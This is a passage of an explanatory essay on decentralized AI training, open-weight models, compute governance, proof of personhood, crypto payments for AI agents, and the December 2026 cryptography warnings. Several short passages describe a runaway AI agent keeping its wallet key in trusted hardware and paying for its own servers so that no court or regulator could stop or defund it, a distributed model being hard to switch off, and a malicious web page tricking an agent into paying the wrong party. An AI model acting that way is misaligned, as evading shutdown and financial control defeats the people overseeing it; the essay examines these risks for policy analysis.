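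Agora splits the model's 32 layers into seven stages, and each machine holds only one. Each batch of text passes through one machine per stage, and the corrections return along the same route. The intermediate results would normally be too large for a home connection, so the design confines them to a small set of directions and shrinks them a hundredfold. Several machines hold copies of each stage. Every 20 steps, they average 5% of their parameters in the background, so each parameter is averaged once every 400 steps.

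With this arrangement, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory is enough to take part. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, 330 contributor nodes participated, more than half of them using RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Per unit of computing capacity, the network processed text at 63% of the rate of a data-centre cluster.

Avraham and colleagues judge the result by training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text, rather than by benchmark scores. Pluralis-8B's loss stayed close to, but slightly above, that of a reference run on a dedicated cluster. The reference run used the same compression, so the comparison measures the harm from unreliable machines and connections but not from compression.

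Some 612 clients tried to join, but 404 never got in, mostly because Pluralis admitted only about 60 contributors at a time. More machines would not necessarily have helped, since additional copies of a stage also drift apart. Larger models suit the method better because doubling the width of the layers doubles the data that passes between stages but quadruples the computation, which leaves more time to send the data.

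### A thousand times below the frontier

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens of text. For each token, each parameter needs roughly two arithmetic operations when the model makes a prediction and four more when the program works out the correction. For Covenant-72B, this gives 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. For Pluralis-8B, it gives about 2.6 × 10²², a little below the 3.1 × 10²² that Avraham and colleagues measured.

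Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to the latest usable estimate for a frontier model, from 2025. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* implies this figure by describing a hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations as a hundred times larger than Grok 4's. Newer frontier models have probably used more.

For comparison, the nonprofit Open Athena began training a model in September 2026 for Marin, another open project. The model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the foundation of Jen-Hsun Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori donated the compute.

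| Model | Tokens of text | Operations | Grok 4's compute is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 times |
| Covenant-72B | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,050 times |
| Marin (planned) | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 200 times |

One donation from a chip billionaire's foundation paid for about five times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. The work done on donated compute has a public record of its code, experiments and training logs, which makes it more open than many crypto projects, but it depends on the donors.

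Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that the compute used in the largest decentralized training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while that of frontier training grew 5-fold a year. At those rates, the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year, so a thousandfold gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years, or mid-2031. Covenant-72B did not keep up this pace. By the rule above, it took less than twice the compute of Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research's decentralized network the year before.

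Epoch AI thinks the engineering could work at frontier scale but doubts that anyone will gather enough chips. It counted the equivalent of 15.7 million Nvidia H100s worldwide, compared with about 300,000 in the largest data centres. The difficulty is getting the chips' owners to take part. The largest collaboration of this kind so far is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak it could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a model like GPT-4 but not a frontier model in 2025. Bitcoin miners have about $30 billion of equipment. It can't train AI, but the same money spent on AI chips would support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

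The contrast between Bitcoin and Folding@home is the best argument for paying participants in tokens, since Bitcoin's miners expect to earn money and Folding@home's volunteers do not. But Bitcoin's miners receive a currency that people already want, while a training network has to find customers for its model, or speculators for its token, before it can pay anyone. Epoch AI estimates that rapid growth could last another three to six years and concludes that decentralized developers probably won't reach frontier amounts of compute this decade.

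### Many machines, one owner

Training a model across many sites does not by itself spread out control, because the largest companies can use the same methods across their own data centres. They have reason to, since few places can supply several gigawatts of electricity. Epoch AI worked through an example in which a 4,800-kilometre fibre network lets 23 data centres near American gas power plants train one model together. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Google has already split a Gemini training run across neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Better methods for training across distant sites may therefore help the largest companies at least as much as their challengers.

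Conversely, one person can control a network whose machines have many owners. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of a network presented as having no controller. According to Unchained, Dare also alleged that Steeves had suspended the token payments that Covenant's team lived on. Dare and Steeves had written a paper on Gauntlet together, and these accusations are one side of a bitter quarrel. But if they are true, the most successful decentralized training project depended on one man's goodwill.

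Pluralis acknowledges that its training run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes" (Avraham et al.). A company server controlled which machines could join and could shut one out by not renewing its credentials. Only Pluralis ran the first and last stages, which had about 30% of the network's computing capacity.

### A model that nobody holds whole

Pluralis also wants to change who can own a model. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and contributors will want a return. If any of them can take a copy of the finished weights, nobody has to pay for access. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) therefore proposes preventing every participant from assembling the full weights. The network would sell access to the model and share the revenue.

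Even if the model is divided into stages, someone could collect them all by rejoining repeatedly. Long and colleagues address this by repeatedly changing how the stages fit together. Suppose one stage ends by multiplying its results by a matrix V, and the next begins by multiplying them by a matrix U. The network draws a random invertible matrix T, replaces V with VT and U with T⁻¹U, and then discards T. Because VT × T⁻¹U = VU, the model as a whole behaves exactly as before, but a stage copied before the change no longer fits one copied after it.

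In tests on models with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 such changes left the predictions almost unchanged, and making one every 30 seconds slowed the answers by 3%. Repairing a mismatched set of stages took at least 60% as much text as training the model from scratch. All this assumes that no attacker controls a large part of the network. In the Pluralis-8B run, Pluralis had machines in every stage and regularly saved copies of each, so it could have assembled the full model itself.

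The design prevents copying, but somebody still has to choose the training text, set the price, admit participants and update the software. If participants voted by token, the largest holders would again have the most influence. An unhappy minority also couldn't take a copy of the model and develop it separately, which is the best remedy available to users of an open-weight model. They could only stop contributing. In this respect an unextractable model resembles a closed lab with a great many shareholders. Buterin's plan to split weights between countries differs in that each government would knowingly hold a veto.

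A model split across hundreds of private machines may also be hard to switch off. The position paper *Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* acknowledges this but argues that decentralized training would reduce the risks of frontier models overall, partly because it brings new forms of governance. That depends on whether participants can agree to stop and enforce that decision, which no training run has yet required them to do.

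### Open weights from well-funded labs

Companies that train models conventionally and publish the weights have spread far more capability than any decentralized training run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from the testing firm Artificial Analysis's benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. The true gap may be wider, since developers can tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Even a ten-month lag is much shorter than Covenant-72B's.

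None of this needs a blockchain, but it does need a few firms to keep giving away models that are expensive to train. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, writes in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that their long-term future depends more on economics than on ability. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed an open letter supporting open models in 2026. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, but its interests and those of the other signatories could change.

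Alexander thinks open weights could make the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs", because an AI truly belongs to its user only if its weights are open. He adds that people who own such a model still can't improve on it without compute. If the labs stopped publishing weights, everyone else would keep the models they had but fall further behind each month. Decentralized training would matter most in that situation, as a fallback that no single firm could withdraw, even if its models were much worse than the best ones.

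### Compute as a point of control

The concentration that worries advocates of decentralization also makes AI rules enforceable. A safety test, a licence or a pause works only if a government can find the people training dangerous models. The compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer, in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only about a dozen companies own data centres capable of frontier training, even if they spread a run over several sites. They think oversight remains practical with so few companies to watch.

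The opposing view is that a government can just as easily use a short list of companies to take over the technology, favour its friends or censor models' output. Safety rules also tend to suit large firms, which can afford to comply with them. Whether people want to keep this control point will depend on whether they trust their government more than an unknown developer with a powerful model. Which danger is greater depends on how much harm a single uncontrolled model could do. If one could kill millions, it would be hard to defend having no control point, whatever the political benefits.

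The choice is less stark at present because Covenant-72B used only about 1/200 of the 10²⁶ operations at which the revoked American executive order required a report. But a network large enough to challenge the leading labs would also be large enough to undermine rules that rely on monitoring big data centres. Epoch AI similarly says that decentralized training limits the scale of models that such rules can affect.

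Reinforcement learning could shift the balance. A model trained this way produces many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Separate computers can generate the attempts with little communication, so this kind of training should be easier to spread out and harder to monitor, according to Transformer. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes this way to train INTELLECT-2, but it started from QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters that Alibaba had already trained and published. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally.

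## Cryptographic identity, payments and verification

Cryptography may help people who will never own a frontier model limit what its owner can do with it. It can help them tell humans from bots, pay without a bank's permission and check what happened inside someone else's data centre. But these tools work only while the underlying mathematics is sound, and in December 2026 the US government disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of it.

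### One person, one account

Gitcoin's quadratic funding favours projects with many small donors, so one donor with a hundred fake accounts can exploit it. AI makes such accounts easy to create and convincing. A proof of personhood is meant to prevent this by showing that an account belongs to a unique human, ideally without revealing who.

The best-known private scheme is World ID, from a project called Worldcoin until 2024 and now World. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded its developer, Tools for Humanity, so he has a stake both in the technology behind the bots and in a remedy for them. A new user, say Ana, goes through five steps:

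1. World's app creates a secret number on Ana's phone. She then visits an Orb, a metal ball with cameras, which photographs her face and irises and checks that she is a live person.
2. The Orb turns the pattern of each iris into a string of bits, the iris code. Two photographs of one eye never produce exactly the same code, so the system measures what share of the bits differ. A small share means the same eye.
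3. World compares Ana's code with all earlier ones. Several organizations each hold a random-looking piece of every code and do the comparison jointly, so none of them sees a whole code.
4. If nothing matches, World adds a scrambled version of Ana's secret number to a public list.
5. When Ana joins a website, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that she knows the secret behind some entry on the list. It also sends a tag computed from her secret and the website's name. If she tries to open a second account there, the tag is the same and the site can refuse. Another site gets a different tag, so the two sites can't use the tags to link her accounts.

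The comparison has to be very accurate. With 18 million people on the list, an error rate of one in a million per comparison would produce about 18 false matches for each newcomer, and World would turn nearly everyone away. To reject fewer than one honest newcomer in a thousand, World needs an error rate below one in 18 billion. This is why it scans irises, which are far more distinctive than faces.

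Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, wanted to verify a billion people but had verified nearly 18 million by April 2026, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Business Insider report. Tinder, Zoom and DocuSign have added World ID checks. However, Tools for Humanity began cutting staff in June, as TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026) also reports, and its heads of information security and of legal and privacy affairs had recently left.

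In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning, finding the data collection excessive. In December 2024, Bavaria's data protection authority told World to give users a proper way to delete their data. Brazil's regulator barred it from paying people for scans in January 2025, because payment can undermine free consent. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the data it had collected there. These objections concern what happens at the Orb, so the zero-knowledge proof in step 5 does not address them.

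### Buterin's four worries

Buterin raised four concerns about such schemes in a July 2023 essay, *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* The company has since responded to each.

| Worry | Response | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy: iris data may reveal sex, ethnicity or illness, and anyone who scans an eye might learn whether its owner has enrolled | The Orb deletes its photographs after sending encrypted copies to the user's phone, and separate organizations hold the pieces of each code | Those organizations could collude |
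| Access: many people live far from an Orb | More Orbs, and an app for more than 150 countries | Proof of being human still requires a visit to an Orb |
| Centralization: the Orb's maker could secretly create fake humans | Published designs and software, and plans for other manufacturers | A user can't check that a particular Orb matches the published design |
| Security: thieves could hack phones, coerce people or fool the cameras | Checks for live eyes, and a face check on the phone | A coerced person passes both |

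EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that the app is now more widely available and that an Orb is still needed.

Centralization is the most serious of the four, partly because good privacy makes it worse. If the Orb's maker added a million people who do not exist, no website could distinguish their proofs from Ana's. Buterin suggested having several manufacturers, auditing devices at random, and eventually combining biometrics with systems in which people vouch for one another.

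A real person can also sell an account. In 2023 a black market in World credentials appeared in China, with prices reportedly as low as $30. At that price a thousand votes cost $30,000, which isn't much for a company or a government. Buterin suggested letting the seller return to an Orb and cancel the old credential, so that buyers could not rely on their purchase. This does little against renting, since an owner who earns a regular income from an account has no reason to cancel it. A face check makes renting less convenient, but the renter can pay the owner to look into the phone.

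World ID can therefore make mass manipulation more expensive. It does not reduce a lab's control over its models, and it gives whoever runs the Orbs a say in who counts as human. But the cryptography can be used without an Orb. The open-source toolkit that World released in September is for age checks and digital identity more generally (McConvey, 2026, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*). A government could use the same kind of proof with its own identity cards, which would make the state the gatekeeper.

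### Software with a wallet

Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, has argued that AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) cannot get bank accounts but can get crypto wallets. A blockchain account needs no name or passport, only a private key, which is a secret number used to sign payments. Any program that can use the key can spend the money in the account.

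Agents usually pay in stablecoins because prices in dollars are easier to plan around. In 2025 Coinbase introduced x402, a standard for these payments. An agent requests data from a website, which returns a price and a payment address. The agent signs a payment and repeats its request with the signature attached. An intermediary checks the signature and submits the payment to the blockchain, and the site releases the data. The exchange can take seconds and cost a fraction of a cent, so an agent can buy a single article or database query without opening an account with every supplier.

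An AI agent's owner can put the agent's money in a wallet whose program enforces a daily spending limit and a list of permitted recipients. This matters because a malicious web page can trick an agent into paying the wrong person, and a blockchain payment has no equivalent of a card refund.

Coinbase counted more than 100 million x402 payments by December 2025, but the number of payments is a poor measure of demand when the payments are tiny. The first big surge, in October 2025, came largely from people buying a speculative coin called PING. Visa, Mastercard and Stripe have also developed ways for AI agents to pay, so an agent doesn't need a blockchain just to shop.

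Stablecoins free users from some gatekeepers, but not from the companies that issue the coins. The two largest issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze their coins at any address. In August 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where crypto payments come from, and Circle then froze its coins at addresses connected with the service. A US law enacted in July 2025 requires issuers to be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze coins. A dissident whose bank has closed her account may still be able to use stablecoins, but probably not if the US government is targeting her.

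The opposite worry is that software could hold money with no accountable owner. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot on social media. The bot then promoted a joke coin, and the bot's holdings rose above a million dollars. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, could still control the wallet. But if an AI agent kept its wallet key inside trusted hardware and paid for its own servers, a court might have nobody it could order to stop the agent. Issuers could freeze the agent's stablecoins, but nobody could freeze its bitcoin. If users can keep money beyond any government's reach, a runaway AI could do the same, and regulators could not cut off its funds.

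World proposes linking agents to verified people. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World's new tools for banks include checks on agents. A bank could learn that a unique human is behind an agent, which would help it limit each person to one free trial or one vote. But if the proof hides who that human is, a defrauded customer can't use it to find out whom to sue. Holding the person accountable requires someone who can uncover the name, and whoever has that power becomes another gatekeeper.

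Even an agent with money in its own wallet usually runs on a company's model, which the company can switch off.

### Checking a model without seeing it

Governments and customers often have to trust a lab to say truthfully which model it runs. A zero-knowledge proof could replace that trust. The lab first publishes a short fingerprint of the model's weights, which commits it to those weights without revealing them. Running a model is mostly multiplication and addition, so the lab can write the calculation as a list of equations. With each answer, it proves that the equations hold for the committed weights and the customer's question. If it switched to a cheaper model, it could not produce a valid proof.

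Proofs for large models take a lot of computing time. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang proved a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. An ordinary answer takes many passes, and frontier models are much larger. The proof also shows only which model ran, not whether that model is safe.

Trusted hardware is much faster. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key. When the chip loads a program into its sealed area, it computes and signs the program's fingerprint. Users check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the fingerprint against the published software. Apple has used this method for AI on its servers since 2024, and NEAR's private chat service, part of Polosukhin's "user-owned AI", also uses it.

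Here users have to trust the chip's maker and anyone with physical access to the chip. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so it is a modest problem when a cloud company protects its customers' data from outsiders, but a serious one when an inspector wants to check the cloud company itself.

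A treaty limiting the size of training runs would be harder to verify, because inspectors would need evidence that no undeclared runs had taken place. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally record fingerprints of the weights they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and match the records to the runs a company had declared. If 1% of a data centre's chips had worked on a secret run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Zero-knowledge proofs or trusted hardware could confirm that the records were genuine without giving inspectors the weights.

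This remains a design, and no government uses it to enforce a limit on training. It also can't detect undeclared data centres, so it would have to be combined with tracking of chip sales. A company might still welcome it as a way to show a rival or a foreign government, without revealing trade secrets, that it was keeping to an agreement.

### A weekly permit for AI chips

Buterin took the idea further in *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025). He preferred to start with legal liability for harm that AI causes. If that proved too weak, he wanted the world to be able to cut its available compute by 90–99% for one or two years, to have more time to prepare for superintelligence.

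Buterin's mechanism would put a trusted chip in all industrial-scale AI hardware. Three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, would each sign a message every week, and the hardware would keep running only if it received all three signatures. The message would be the same for every machine, so the bodies could not shut down one country's machines and exempt another's. He suggested that the hardware might also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, which would stop the bodies from secretly giving signatures to a favoured party.

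If all three signatures are required, any one body can stop the machines. This makes a pause easy to start, but it also makes accidental stops more likely. Suppose each body independently fails to sign in 1% of weeks because of a fault or a political quarrel. The machines would then stop in about 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year. If two of the three signatures were enough, accidental stops would happen only about once in 65 years, but a body that wanted a pause would need another body to withhold its signature too.

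The hardware would also have to be hard to tamper with, and TEE.fail suggests that this is difficult to achieve. Millions of AI chips already in use lack the mechanism. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that kill switches in chips would help hackers and hostile states. A government that agreed to the scheme could also keep unrestricted chips for its army, and the pause would then increase its lead.

Buterin's proposal uses tools from crypto for a purpose that many crypto advocates would dislike. It relies on compute as a point of control and gives public bodies a new power. The all-or-nothing rule limits favouritism, so it is better than a licence that a single government can withdraw from its enemies. But everyone would depend on three institutions that somebody would have to choose.

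### The warning of 2 December 2026

In a joint statement that day, the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, and two other US cybersecurity bodies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat but urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, and eight technology companies backed them. In an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti called such a warning "quite rare".

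Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding the methods. The replacement standards use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. On 30 November, Anthropic had published other research, on the lattice mathematics behind some of those standards. Mowshowitz, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), notes that the warnings were prompted by the secret findings, not by this research.

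Srinivasan argued that AI provably cannot solve cryptographic equations. AI has since helped to find flaws in some of them, but that doesn't mean anyone can read the world's messages. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took OpenAI and Anthropic's statement as a strong sign that no collapse was imminent. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called the move a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

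Part of the confusion comes from the word "broken", which cryptographers use for any scheme that can be attacked much faster than its designers intended, even if nobody could carry out the attack. The best attack on a good 256-bit elliptic curve, a common basis for digital signatures, should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would take 11 trillion years. If a new method took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the attack would still take the same machine 40,000 years. An attack of 2⁸⁰ steps would take it two weeks.

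Only a small group of people knows which of these cases applies. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, a curve used across much of the internet, was broken in the cryptographers' sense. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's advice that there may be an attack on 256-bit curves that needs no quantum computer. Soghoian reports both views but notes that NIST, which sets civilian standards, has named no affected algorithms.

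In response to these fragments, the Ethereum Foundation warned on 6 December that today's computers could attack BN254, a curve behind many zero-knowledge proofs, and told Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) adds that the foundation considers the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets safe. But *Buterin Says Ethereum Validator Crypto Is No Longer Comfortably Safe* (Halvorsen, 2026) reports that Buterin, who has called for disclosure, now doubts the security of the curve used to sign blocks by Ethereum's validators, the computers that secure the network. He is moving Ethereum's plans towards cryptography based on hash functions, which scramble data irreversibly. He cited unverified "whisper networks". Nine Bitcoin developers had said three days earlier that they knew of no concrete attack.

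The damage from a practical attack would depend on the tool. Someone who broke the curve behind a zero-knowledge proof could forge proofs, then use them to withdraw other people's deposits from Tornado Cash or pass off fake identities as real people. World ID launched with proofs on BN254, so any part of it that still uses that curve needs replacing. Breaking a wallet's signature scheme would let a thief empty it. Intel's attestations use P-256, so an attack on that curve could let a tampered machine pass inspection. The three bodies in Buterin's pause would need signatures that stay secure for as long as the chips last.

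### Who learns first

The labs now know of weaknesses in systems that their competitors, customers and critics use, an advantage that has little to do with selling AI. They decided with one government what to reveal. They appear to have behaved responsibly by reporting the findings and restricting access to them. But their restraint is voluntary, and they won't publish the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how long the labs or the government knew. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA knew of the weaknesses earlier and kept them secret to exploit them.

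Publishing the AI labs' findings in full would help attackers before most people had upgraded. Naming the affected algorithms without the method would be a compromise, though attackers would still learn where to look. The labs could instead publish something like a zero-knowledge proof, which would let others check their claims without seeing the attacks. Google researchers did this in March 2026 to prove that they had a more efficient quantum attack on elliptic curves.

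Secrecy may not protect anyone for long, because open-weight models trail the best public ones by months and, as the labs note, American companies are not the only ones doing this research. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography* that the US government's deadlines for its most important systems are 2030 and 2031. The two labs are also making their models refuse to help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, which is sensible but could make it harder for independent developers to test their defences.

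Decentralized networks are at a particular disadvantage when they need to replace their cryptography. A company can order its engineers to do it. On Bitcoin, the people who run the software have to agree on a new signature scheme, and then every owner has to move their coins to a new address. Owners who have died or lost their keys can't. The community would have to choose between freezing those coins, which Bitcoin's rules were supposed to make impossible, and leaving them to the first person who can forge the old signatures.
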